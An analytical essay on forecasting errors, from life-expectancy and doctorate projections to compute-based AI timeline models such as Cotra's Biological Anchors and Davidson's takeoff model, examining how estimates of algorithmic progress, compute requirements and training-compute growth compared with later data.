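Keilman was optimistic partly because of cohort life expectancy, the average lifespan of people born in a given year. The usual statistic, period life expectancy, combines the death rates at every age in a single calendar year. In ten developed countries, cohort life expectancy for people born between 1880 and 1915 had risen about twice as fast as period life expectancy did in recent decades.

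More recent research suggests that this faster growth is ending. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied 23 high-income countries. For people born from 1900 to 1938, cohort life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years per birth year. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. For people born from 1939 to 2000, six forecasting methods give gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, 37–52% smaller than before.

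These are forecasts too, and past forecasts of life expectancy were usually too low. Andrade and colleagues therefore tested five of the methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose mortality is already known, and several underestimated life expectancy. For the leading countries, the past errors were 13–79% as large as the gap between the new forecasts and the straight line, excluding one imprecise method. The same bias could explain part of the slowdown, in some cases most of it, but not all.

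The best evidence for the slowdown comes from death rates already on record rather than from a forecast. In Switzerland, children under five account for 54% of the slowdown. Earlier generations gained a lot from falling child mortality, but so few young children now die that little further gain is possible. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, the gain would be 0.32 years per birth year.

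Keilman and Kristoffersen (2020), in *European Mortality Forecasts*, found that the long run of upward revisions to official life expectancy forecasts seems to have ended in some European countries. Someone who saw past limits broken and learned to always extend the trend could now be guilty of assumption drag.

### Nine forecasts with one mistake

Agreement among several forecasters does not prove that an assumption still holds. *Predicting doctorate production in the U.S.A. Some lessons for long-range forecasters* (1990) examines nine major forecasts, made independently by different groups, of how many doctorates American universities would award in the 1970s. As a set they were consistently too high, although one was quite accurate.

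The main cause was the forecasters' shared assumption that students would pursue doctorates at close to existing rates, even though demand for graduates in traditional jobs was falling. The article calls this assumption drag. The one accurate forecast suggests that forecasters could have done better at the time, but one success in nine could also be luck.

Averaging the forecasts wouldn't have helped much. Suppose nine forecasts each have a random error of about 6%, plus a shared error of 10%. Averaging them reduces the random part to about 2%, but the shared 10% remains. So before counting forecasts as separate evidence, an auditor should check where their assumptions came from. For example, Davidson's 2023 forecast of human-level AI built on Cotra's model, so the gap of only seven years between their medians is weak support for either.

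### Measuring slow updating

Economists have a way to estimate how slowly a group of forecasters responds to news. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, regress forecast errors on forecast revisions:

outcome − new average forecast = *b* × (new average forecast − old average forecast) + surprise

If forecasters have fully taken the news into account, *b* is zero, because a revision doesn't help predict the remaining error. If *b* is positive, they revised in the right direction but not far enough. If *b* is negative, they revised too far, as forecasters do when they mistake noise for a trend.

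The simplest explanation for a positive slope is that some forecasters didn't update. Let λ be the share who kept their old information in a given period. The new average forecast is then (1 − λ) times the fully informed forecast, plus λ times the old average. Rearranging gives:

fully informed forecast − new average forecast = λ/(1 − λ) × (new average forecast − old average forecast)

The outcome differs from the fully informed forecast only by surprises nobody could have predicted, so the slope *b* equals λ/(1 − λ), where λ is the share of forecasters who did not update in that period. A slope of 1 means that λ is 0.5, so half the forecasters did not update.

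For example, suppose everyone forecasts a life expectancy of 80 and new evidence supports 84. If half of them update, the average rises by 2 years to 82 and is still 2 years too low, so the slope is 1. If only a quarter update, the average rises by 1 year and is still 3 years too low, so the slope is 3 and λ is 0.75.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied this method to American professional forecasters of inflation from 1969 to 2010. The slope was slightly more than 1, which in a quarterly survey implied that the forecasters updated their information every six to seven months on average.

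A slope of 1 could also mean that every forecaster updates every period but gives new data only half the weight noise-free data would deserve. Both explanations lead to the same equation, so you can't tell from the slope alone whether forecasters are inattentive or cautious. Coibion and Gorodnichenko think caution fits professional forecasters reasonably well, because the delay varies with how noisy and how persistent each economic variable is. These factors explain about 20–30% of the variation in delay between countries and variables. Forecasters also updated faster when the news was hard to miss. The delay shrank a few quarters into a recession and was small just after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

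The regression needs outcomes, which most AI timeline forecasts don't have yet. Another test is whether one revision predicts the next. In its 2020 report, the IEA forecast that the world would add 1,092 GW of renewable capacity from 2022 to 2026. It raised the figure to 1,496 GW a year later, and by the following edition the forecast had grown by 76% in two years, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*. Two large revisions in the same direction suggest a pattern, but an auditor would need many more to estimate a slope.

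### Dating the persistence lag

To measure how long an assumption outlived the evidence for it, one needs the date of the first public evidence against it and the date it was revised. Both can be hard to establish.

The auditor needs to count from the date when the evidence against the assumption became public, which may be a year or more after the events it describes. The auditor also has to use the figures that forecasters had then, because official data change, sometimes for decades. The UN changed its estimate of the world's 1950 population seventeen times between 1951 and 1996, according to the National Research Council's *The Accuracy of Past Projections* (2000).

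The first figure that contradicts an assumption may be noise, so it helps to also record the later date when the evidence became clear. Before looking at the forecasts, the auditor should choose a standard for "clear", such as three years in a row of figures outside the projected range. Otherwise hindsight will make the evidence seem to have become clear earlier than it did.

To date when forecasters dropped an assumption, the auditor needs the last edition that used it and the first that didn't. French forecasters still assumed a ceiling on life expectancy in 1986 but not in their 1995 forecast, so they could have changed their minds at any time in those nine years. If a forecaster still hasn't revised the assumption, the auditor can only give a minimum for how long it has outlived the evidence.

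Updating a forecast's starting figure doesn't revise the assumption behind it. The IEA updated its solar figures every year, but in the main scenario of its 2022 edition, the world still added only about 255 GW a year in the 2030s, slightly more than the roughly 230 GW added in 2022. Unearthed had publicly criticised this nearly flat projection in November 2017, so the lag was at least about five years. Counted from the first errors in Hoekstra's graph, which begins with the 2002 edition, the lag is closer to two decades.

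### Do reviews make forecasts more accurate?

Keilman (2008), in *European Demographic Forecasts Have Not Become More Accurate*, found no improvement over 25 years in the official population forecasts of 14 European countries. Population forecasters have reviewed their old forecasts for decades, which should have helped them spot outdated assumptions sooner. They also had better data, theories and methods by the end of the 25 years. Keilman's explanation is that people's behaviour had meanwhile become harder to predict.

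The National Research Council found that UN forecasts of population growth from the late 1960s had about two-thirds the error of those from the late 1950s. Improvements on that scale didn't continue after 1970.

Most of the apparent improvement in later population forecasts disappeared when the Council compared forecasts of the same length. The average error in forecasts of countries' populations in 2000 fell from 18% for a 1972 forecast to 4% for a 1994 forecast, but the 1972 forecast looked 28 years ahead and the 1994 forecast only six. Errors typically grow by about 2.5 percentage points for every additional five years.

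Neither study tested the effect of reviews directly. That would require comparing forecasters who reviewed their work with similar forecasters who didn't, because accuracy might have declined without reviews. Keilman recommends publishing population forecasts as probabilities, so that users can see how uncertain they are.

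## What moved the dates in compute-based timeline models?

The two best-known compute-based timeline models are Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020 and Tom Davidson's takeoff model of 2023. For now, the "error" in their dates is the gap between those dates and what forecasters expect today.

Two people have compared the models' growth rates with later data, and they reached different conclusions about the main source of error. Scott Alexander attributes the error to the estimate of algorithmic progress. A 2025 rerun of Davidson's model suggests that the assumed compute requirement mattered more.

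### Cotra's model

Cotra first estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, by multiplying three quantities:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the amount of thinking a person does in one second. Cotra started from about 10¹⁵ operations a second for the human brain and raised this tenfold, to 10¹⁶, to allow for the cruder designs of 2020. *H* is the effective horizon, roughly how long the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. *N* is the number of horizons it needs to train on, which rises with its number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network). Cotra assumed about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

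The horizon was the biggest source of uncertainty, since Cotra found anything from one second to several years plausible. If a model needs 10¹⁵ horizons, training takes 10³¹ FLOP when each lasts one second and 10³⁸ FLOP when each lasts 10⁷ seconds, or about four months.

Cotra split this range into short, medium and long horizons and added three other hypotheses. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Under the genome anchor, a model needs about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor is the computation all animal brains performed over evolutionary history.

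| Hypothesis | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Algorithms halve it every | Largest possible gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

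Cotra then gave each hypothesis a probability and mixed them into one distribution. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and mainly criticized this "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. A mixture treats the anchors as competing answers, so its distribution spans the full range of their estimates. Treating them as noisy measurements of one quantity would give a much narrower distribution.

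The other half of the model is how much compute a developer can afford. Cotra assumed somebody would spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025, which would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Spending would then double about every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. The forecast date is when the compute a developer can afford overtakes the compute required, which is falling.

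By 2040, spending has grown 181-fold and each dollar buys 64 times more computation, so a developer can afford about 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Under the medium-horizon hypothesis, better algorithms have by then cut the requirement a thousandfold, to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, still about 6.5 times what the developer can afford. The gap closes in 2043 if spending keeps doubling, or by 2047 through cheaper hardware alone if spending stops growing in 2040.

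Mixing all six hypotheses gave a median of about 2050, but the date was sensitive to the settings. A table in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's best guess as an 18% chance by 2036, slightly above the 15% in Cotra's own later recap. The conservative settings give 2% by 2036 and a median of 2090, and the aggressive ones give 45% by 2036.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Davidson kept this framework and added the effect of AI on its own development. In the model, as Alexander describes it on Astral Codex Ten, early systems attract investors, who pay for larger training runs, and later systems do part of the research on algorithms and chips. A parameter borrowed from economics sets how much the remaining human and physical tasks slow everything else.

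Davidson's rough numbers show why the loop could be strong. Doubling software efficiency took about 40,000 researcher-years when he wrote, and he assumed it would take 100 times as many, or 4 million, by the time AI could do all the work. The compute used to train such an AI could run perhaps 100 million copies of it. If the copies worked in parallel without loss, they would supply 4 million researcher-years in about two weeks, though Davidson's own estimate is about a month.

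The model also needs an estimate of the effective compute required for AI that can do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value. Davidson estimated that going from 20% to 100% would require one to nine orders of magnitude more effective compute, most likely about four, and he expected it to take about three years. He also guessed that investors would "wake up" to AI around 2034. In 2023, Alexander already thought that date was far too late.

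### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra took most of the evidence on algorithmic progress from a single study. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had retrained six image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019, stopping each one when it matched AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of 1.7 a year.

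The other evidence suggested similar or somewhat slower rates. The running time of software for a standard type of optimisation problem had halved every 13 months for two decades. Cotra's adviser Paul Christiano read an older study of six fields as consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than most of this evidence showed, with halving times of two to three and a half years.

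In the passage Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra gives two reasons for this. Researchers can optimise directly for a well-defined benchmark, but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. Cotra warned that this component was the least researched of the model's four main components, and that many readers would want to change it.

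Later estimates of algorithmic progress were mostly higher. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published image-recognition results and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months. Anson Ho and colleagues did the same for language models in 2024 and found a halving time of about eight months, or nearly threefold progress a year. Alexander attributes the difference from the AlexNet estimate to the ease of that task, for which researchers had already found the easy improvements, while much progress remained to be made at the frontier.

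Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, notes that three sources put the halving time between six and eight months: Ho's study, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and *The Price of Progress* (2025). The agreement is weaker than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* instead measures the price of running models, which fell by 5 to 10 times a year for a given benchmark score. Restricting the data to open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware leaves a fall of about threefold a year.

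Other methods give very different answers. A common one is to pick a capability level and measure how fast the least compute used to reach it falls. Aaron Scher did this in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* and got 60-fold by weighting the capability levels by judgement, but the median across levels was 16-fold. With so few models at each level, the method can produce absurdly high rates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after the similarly capable Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that is a factor of 5¹², or 244 million.

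The statistical models have problems too. Ho, who also wrote the Epoch AI survey, assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times lower. He and two colleagues later estimated that the rate was again threefold, with an interval from 2 to 40.

### Data and scale

Much of what these studies call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, reports an experiment that combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, then trained small models on up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for newer designs.

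Multiplying those figures gives a 44-fold gain, but combining the newest design and newest data gave a gain of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The researchers call the two sources mostly independent because their effects on the test score roughly add up, but their compute savings evidently don't multiply. They also think larger models would benefit more from the new designs, many of which are meant to keep large training runs stable.

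How much compute an algorithmic innovation saves seems to depend heavily on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed recent innovations from a small model one at a time and measured how much compute each had saved. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold reduction for 2012 to 2023. They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

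Extending those curves to the training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data contributes a factor of 3.7. Both gains grow with scale. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two gains that grow with scale make up 88% of the total.

The extrapolation is long, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the result applies at about 10²². It also leaves a 6.5-fold gap to Ho's total. But the finding undermines the assumption, shared by Cotra, Davidson and most of the later studies, that better algorithms multiply compute by the same factor at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale, and algorithms would have seemed to improve more slowly if data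 centres had not grown. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also raises this possibility.

The measured rate then also depends on the model used as the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers with one further improvement appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM. The same series is always twice as efficient as a plain transformer, so its rate of improvement against that baseline is zero.

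| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image recognition, matching AlexNet | 1.7 |
| Cotra (2020) | Assumption for a transformative model | 1.2–1.4 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Image recognition, statistical model | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, before fine-tuning | 3 (1.5–64) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running open models, less hardware gains | 3 |
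| MIRI | Least compute to reach a given score | 16 (median), 60 (weighted mean) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1 |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Designs and data together, small models | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including data | 10 (2–50) |

The last row is Ho's current estimate, with an 80% interval. It is higher than the 2024 figure mainly because it includes post-training, when developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Lifland compared many of the same studies in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* and estimated 6.3. At the low end, Gundlach's estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is about 1.6, with data and model size held fixed.

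Cotra's range of 1.2 to 1.4 is below every estimate in the table. But those estimates cover measurable tasks, and nobody has measured algorithmic progress towards transformative AI itself, so Cotra could still be partly right that benchmarks exaggerate it. Ho thinks this argument justifies only a small reduction, because models generalise beyond their benchmarks to some extent.

### How much of the error came from algorithms?

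According to Alexander's figures on Astral Codex Ten, the main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, but the actual rate was 200% (a tripling). They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

These numbers imply an expected growth in physical compute of about 2.8-fold (the expected 3.6-fold growth in effective compute divided by 1.3). Physical compute actually grew 3.6-fold, which happens to be the same figure. Algorithms improved by 2.3 times the expected factor and effective compute grew by 3 times the expected factor, so algorithms account for about 77% of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

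The share of the error due to algorithms depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. It falls to 65% with the 2.1-fold rate of Gundlach and colleagues and to 43% with the small-model figure of 1.57, and it rises to 89% with Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold. If algorithmic gains depend on scale, the split between algorithms and compute is also somewhat artificial, because part of the error in algorithms then comes from underestimating compute.

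Cotra assumed slower progress than the AlexNet study found, which accounts for about 31% of the gap in algorithms. The rest came from applying an image-recognition result to language models.

A faster rate also wouldn't have been enough unless the assumed ceiling on algorithmic gains changed. The dates below are for the medium-horizon example, assuming that spending keeps doubling and the ceiling is a hard stop.

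| Algorithmic progress | Ceiling of 1,000-fold | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every two years | Kept | 2043 |
| Threefold a year | Kept | 2043 |
| Halving every two years | Removed | 2042 |
| Threefold a year | Removed | 2032 |

Faster algorithmic progress alone reaches the ceiling in 2026 instead of 2040, but the developer still has to wait until 2043 for enough compute. Removing only the ceiling changes little because slow progress barely exceeds it. Results differ under the other hypotheses, and a smoother ceiling would make this result less clear-cut. Still, Alexander's claim that fixing algorithmic progress alone would nearly have fixed the forecast holds here only if that fix includes removing the ceiling.

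### The 2025 rerun

Alexander took his data from a report card on Davidson's model that John Crox published in 2025. According to Alexander, Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into the model and got human-level AI in 2030. But Crox made two changes, and the growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. (The starting point is 2040 because Crox used the interactive version of the model, not Davidson's median of 2043.)

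The second change lowered the compute requirement. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research and development, and that they had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Davidson had put the gap between automating 1% and 100% of tasks at six orders of magnitude. Counting up from 2.5% on that basis gives a requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with 10³⁶ in Davidson's model. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox's headline figure of 2030 is the average over a range of scenarios that include both changes.

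The table divides the eleven years between the two changes, averaging over both orders as in the energy example.

| Order of correction | Years due to growth rates | Years due to requirement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rates, then requirement | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Requirement, then growth rates | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Average | 4 | 7 | 11 |

The requirement therefore accounts for more of the change than all the growth rates together. Its share is larger when it is corrected before the growth rates, because a lower requirement saves more time when progress is slow. A 5,000-fold reduction brings the date forward by about nine years if growth is a steady 2.5-fold a year, but by only three and a half if it is 12-fold.

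Those two rates are Crox's figures for expected and observed growth in effective compute; Alexander's are 3.6 and 10.7. Most of the difference is in physical compute, since both use a threefold rate for observed algorithmic progress and similar rates for expected progress (about 1.24 and 1.3). In the interactive model, the starting values for spending combine to give growth of only 1.9-fold a year, and hardware improves very little at first. Alexander's figures imply 2.8-fold growth for spending and hardware together. For observed growth in physical compute, Crox uses 4- to 5-fold and Alexander uses 3.6-fold.

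With Crox's baselines, algorithms explain only about 56% of the gap in growth rates. Even with Alexander's figure of 77%, they would account for only about three of the eleven years in the rerun.

The growth rates are measurements, though uncertain ones, but the new requirement is another judgement, because no one has observed how much compute full automation takes and there is little direct evidence for the 2.5% figure. Crox's conservative scenario uses 1% and a gap of eight orders of magnitude, which gives a requirement of 10³⁵, only ten times lower than Davidson's. The new requirement also depends on algorithmic progress, because Crox used the threefold rate to estimate the effective compute of current systems. The rerun therefore shows that the date is very sensitive to the requirement, but it can't show that Davidson's figure was 5,000 times too high.

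Alexander argues, to the contrary, that the choice among Cotra's anchors hardly matters, because the high and low ones cancel out and the model has twelve orders of magnitude to cross anyway. That is true of dropping the extreme anchors and keeping the middle one, but not of moving the middle one. At the expected growth of 3.6-fold a year, lowering the compute requirement 5,000-fold brings the date forward by nearly seven years.

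### Could the method have worked at all?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that no choice of inputs could fix the method. He distrusted the anchors because an AI need not use computation the way a brain or evolution does. He also expected a paradigm change that a yearly gain in efficiency could not capture, much as no amount of money would have bought a working airliner in 1900. He argued that if the current approach needed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first.

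Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism is aimed at assumptions about how transformative AI will be developed that the report explicitly doesn't make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the model as a way to set limits on the date. That is a reasonable use, and a paradigm that arrives early is compatible with an upper limit. But many readers used the median as a forecast, and a model meant only to set limits needs wide ones. Alexander estimated that Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median.

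So far, events have supported Cotra's view of the paradigm over Yudkowsky's. Alexander finds no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described, and thinks that growth in effective compute has tracked AI progress well. The closest thing to such a shift is the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's survey cites an estimate that, on some benchmarks, early reasoning models improved as much as they would have with about ten times more training compute. That is a large gain, but it still fits on the model's scale of effective compute. Yudkowsky's conclusion that 2050 was too late has held up better than his reasons for it.

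His distrust of the anchors is harder to dismiss. The rerun found that the requirement would be met earlier, but it did so by dropping the comparison with the brain and extrapolating from what existing systems can do. That wasn't possible in 2020, when AI could automate very little, so a brain-based estimate may have been both the best one available and a poor guide.

### Too much resting on one number

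The blogger nostalgebraist objects more narrowly that the model looks elaborate but depends almost entirely on Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing. Alexander replies that every forecast has background conditions, and that the model is still useful because it calculates what follows from Moore's law. He adds that, on the current path, transformative AI would arrive before Moore's law runs out.

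Nostalgebraist added in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had spent the least time on that part of the model. Alexander concedes that this turned out to be the important point. The evidence from the rerun suggests that the compute requirement was also a weak input.

Cotra had entered the price trend and algorithmic progress as single values. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that using distributions would have made the forecast less overconfident. A formal sensitivity analysis might then have shown how much these inputs mattered. Distributions would probably have widened the forecast more than they moved its median, since they don't help much if they are centred on the wrong values. Davidson used distributions for sixteen main parameters and about fifty more, and still got a median of 2043.

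Neither Cotra nor Davidson hid these weaknesses. Anyone could change the halving time in the model's spreadsheet and see a new date. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls that, around that time, he replaced the inputs he disagreed with and got a median of roughly 2030.

### Would a better input have changed the date?

If reasonable people could get either 2030 or 2050 from the same spreadsheet, as Kokotajlo's result suggests, perhaps they chose inputs that gave a date they already found believable. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made this argument to Alexander, saying that if Cotra had started with the right figure for algorithmic progress, the model would have given a date that seemed too early, and she would have changed another input to compensate. The commenter was alleging ordinary motivated reasoning, not dishonesty.

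Alexander had raised the same worry in 2023, that forecasters recheck their inputs when an answer looks strange and stop once it looks sensible. Davidson's date of 2043 matched the prevailing view, which favoured the 2030s or early 2040s. Alexander was less suspicious of Davidson's three-year takeoff, because there was no consensus for it to match and it sounded fairly crazy.

In 2026 he defended Cotra, arguing that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed, which left little room to choose a convenient number. He thinks the other inputs were more or less right, and that even adjusting the study's rate slightly in the other direction would have left the date far too late. The commenter replied that Cotra's 2022 update shortened the timeline through about five changes, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress, so the model did have other inputs that a reasonable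 person could have set differently. However, Cotra made that update before the release of ChatGPT, which really changed opinion.

A 2022 forecasting tournament provides some indirect evidence. It asked superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, about several inputs to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that putting their answers into the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The median superforecaster gave 3.75% when asked for the chance directly. They evidently hadn't chosen the inputs to fit their beliefs about the date, or revised those beliefs to fit the inputs.

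None of this settles what Cotra would have done. In a cleaner test, forecasters would commit to their inputs and explain them before anyone calculated a date, and every later change would be recorded. This matters most for the compute requirement, because it has the widest range of defensible values and no measurement exists to correct it.

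## Were forecasts of computing power wrong?

The compute-based timeline models depend on how fast training runs grow. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers' estimates of growth in the largest runs ranged from less than 1.5-fold to more than 11-fold a year. Others tried to estimate when such growth would become too expensive to continue. Developers have since done many of the training runs these forecasts covered, so we can check both kinds.

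### Doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) was the earliest of these estimates and found the fastest growth. It plotted 15 well-known systems, from the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 to the Go-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. Training compute grew 300,000-fold over that period. The line of best fit showed it doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year.

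Most of the growth came from using more chips at once. From 2012 to 2014 researchers typically trained on one to eight graphics chips, and a few years later some used hundreds. OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually, but thought it could last "several more years". Its co-founder Greg Brockman told a US House committee that the company expected five more years of it.

Growth slowed almost at once. Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days (one of these is 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), and training GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took about 3,640. The record for training compute had roughly doubled in 31 months, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have increased it more than 500-fold.

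### When would training become unaffordable?

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) calculated how long anyone could afford to continue OpenAI's trend. AlphaGo Zero had cost perhaps $10 million, including trial runs. Chip prices were falling too slowly to offset much of the growth, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about what Amazon or Google then spent on research in a year. Carey also assumed that the US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the same share it had spent on the Manhattan Project.

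Going from $10 million to $20 billion takes 3.3 tenfold increases, or roughly four years. Government money would add another year or so, and much cheaper specialised chips would add three or four more. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

This was correct as an upper bound, but it doesn't explain why the trend ended. GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million to train, so growth slowed when Carey's limit for a company was still thousands of times the cost of the largest training runs.

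Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, again projected the cost of training twenty months after GPT-3, still assuming that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. They calculated that one training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. Halving the price of compute every two years would delay this only to May 2027. Chips would run out sooner, because by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. The trend therefore had to break within two or three years.

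They also saw signs that growth in compute had already slowed, since GPT-3 was less than a fifth of the size their trend line implied. They concluded that future progress would depend more on algorithms than on scale, and advised governments to prioritize talent over outspending rivals on compute. They expected compute to keep growing more slowly but didn't estimate how fast. It then grew at least fourfold a year.

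Another of Lohn and Musser's estimates was much better. Using equations that relate a language model's size to the compute it needs, they guessed that GPT-4 would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days. Epoch AI estimates that it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 240,000 petaflop/s-days. An error of a factor of two is small here, although Lohn and Musser had defined GPT-4 as a model a hundred times bigger than GPT-3.

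### From 3.4 months to six

The slow start to the 2020s led to an estimate of growth in computing power that was too low. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and found that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years since 2018. Returning to OpenAI's trend would have taken a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2–1.5 billion.

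In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues explained both results with a much larger dataset of 123 systems. They argued that a separate group of very large models had appeared in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo. A trend line that runs from ordinary models to these very large ones looks too steep, while one that starts with the very large models looks too flat. Compute for ordinary models had doubled about every six months since 2010. Compute for the very large models had doubled about every ten months, but this estimate rested on only 16 models, and Sevilla and colleagues weren't confident that the two groups were distinct.

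In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates and recommended a figure of 4- to 5-fold growth a year. For the largest models since 2018, it found growth of 4.2-fold a year without two versions of AlphaGo and 3.3-fold with them.

It also examined what a forecaster could have known just before GPT-3. In data up to June 2020, training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold a year for the largest. Extending those rates from GPT-3 to the release of GPT-4 gives a range of roughly 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which includes GPT-4's actual figure. So public data already supported a reasonable, though rather vague, forecast in 2020.

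| Estimate | Data | Yearly growth | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2018) | 15 systems | 11.5-fold | The record roughly doubled in the 31 months to GPT-3 |
| Lyzhov (2021) | OpenAI's data plus seven models | Less than 1.5-fold since 2018 | Growth resumed |
| Lohn and Musser (2022) | OpenAI's trend line | 11.5-fold, until money or chips run out | The trend had already broken |
| Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | 123 systems | About 4-fold; 2.3-fold for the largest | The largest runs grew 4- to 5-fold |
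| Epoch AI (2024) | About three times as many estimates | 4- to 5-fold | Held until mid-2025; no larger run is known since |

Epoch AI also used the six-month doubling time in 2022 to project that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an upper limit of 1.4 × 10²⁶. The actual record that year was about 5 × 10²⁶, six times the central figure. Epoch AI had assumed that growth would gradually slow to the pace of Moore's law, but this lowered the 2025 figure by a factor of only about 1.5. Most of the error must therefore come from the starting level and the growth rate.

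Carey's calculation, redone in the same projection with the slower growth rate, shows that developers could afford to continue for another 8 to 18 years, rather than the 3.5 to 10 Carey originally estimated. The spending limit was almost the same in both calculations, so when the money runs out depends heavily on the growth rate.

### Extrapolating from GPT-3 to 2026

GPT-3 came out in May 2020 and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. At OpenAI's rate of one doubling every 3.4 months, that figure would grow about 2.4 million-fold in six years. It would grow 4,096-fold if it quadrupled every year, and 15,625-fold if it grew fivefold every year.

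The largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest in July 2026. Companies seldom publish these figures now, so there may have been a larger run.

| Growth from GPT-3 | July 2025 (FLOP) | May 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 8 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Fivefold a year | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.7 × 10²⁷ |
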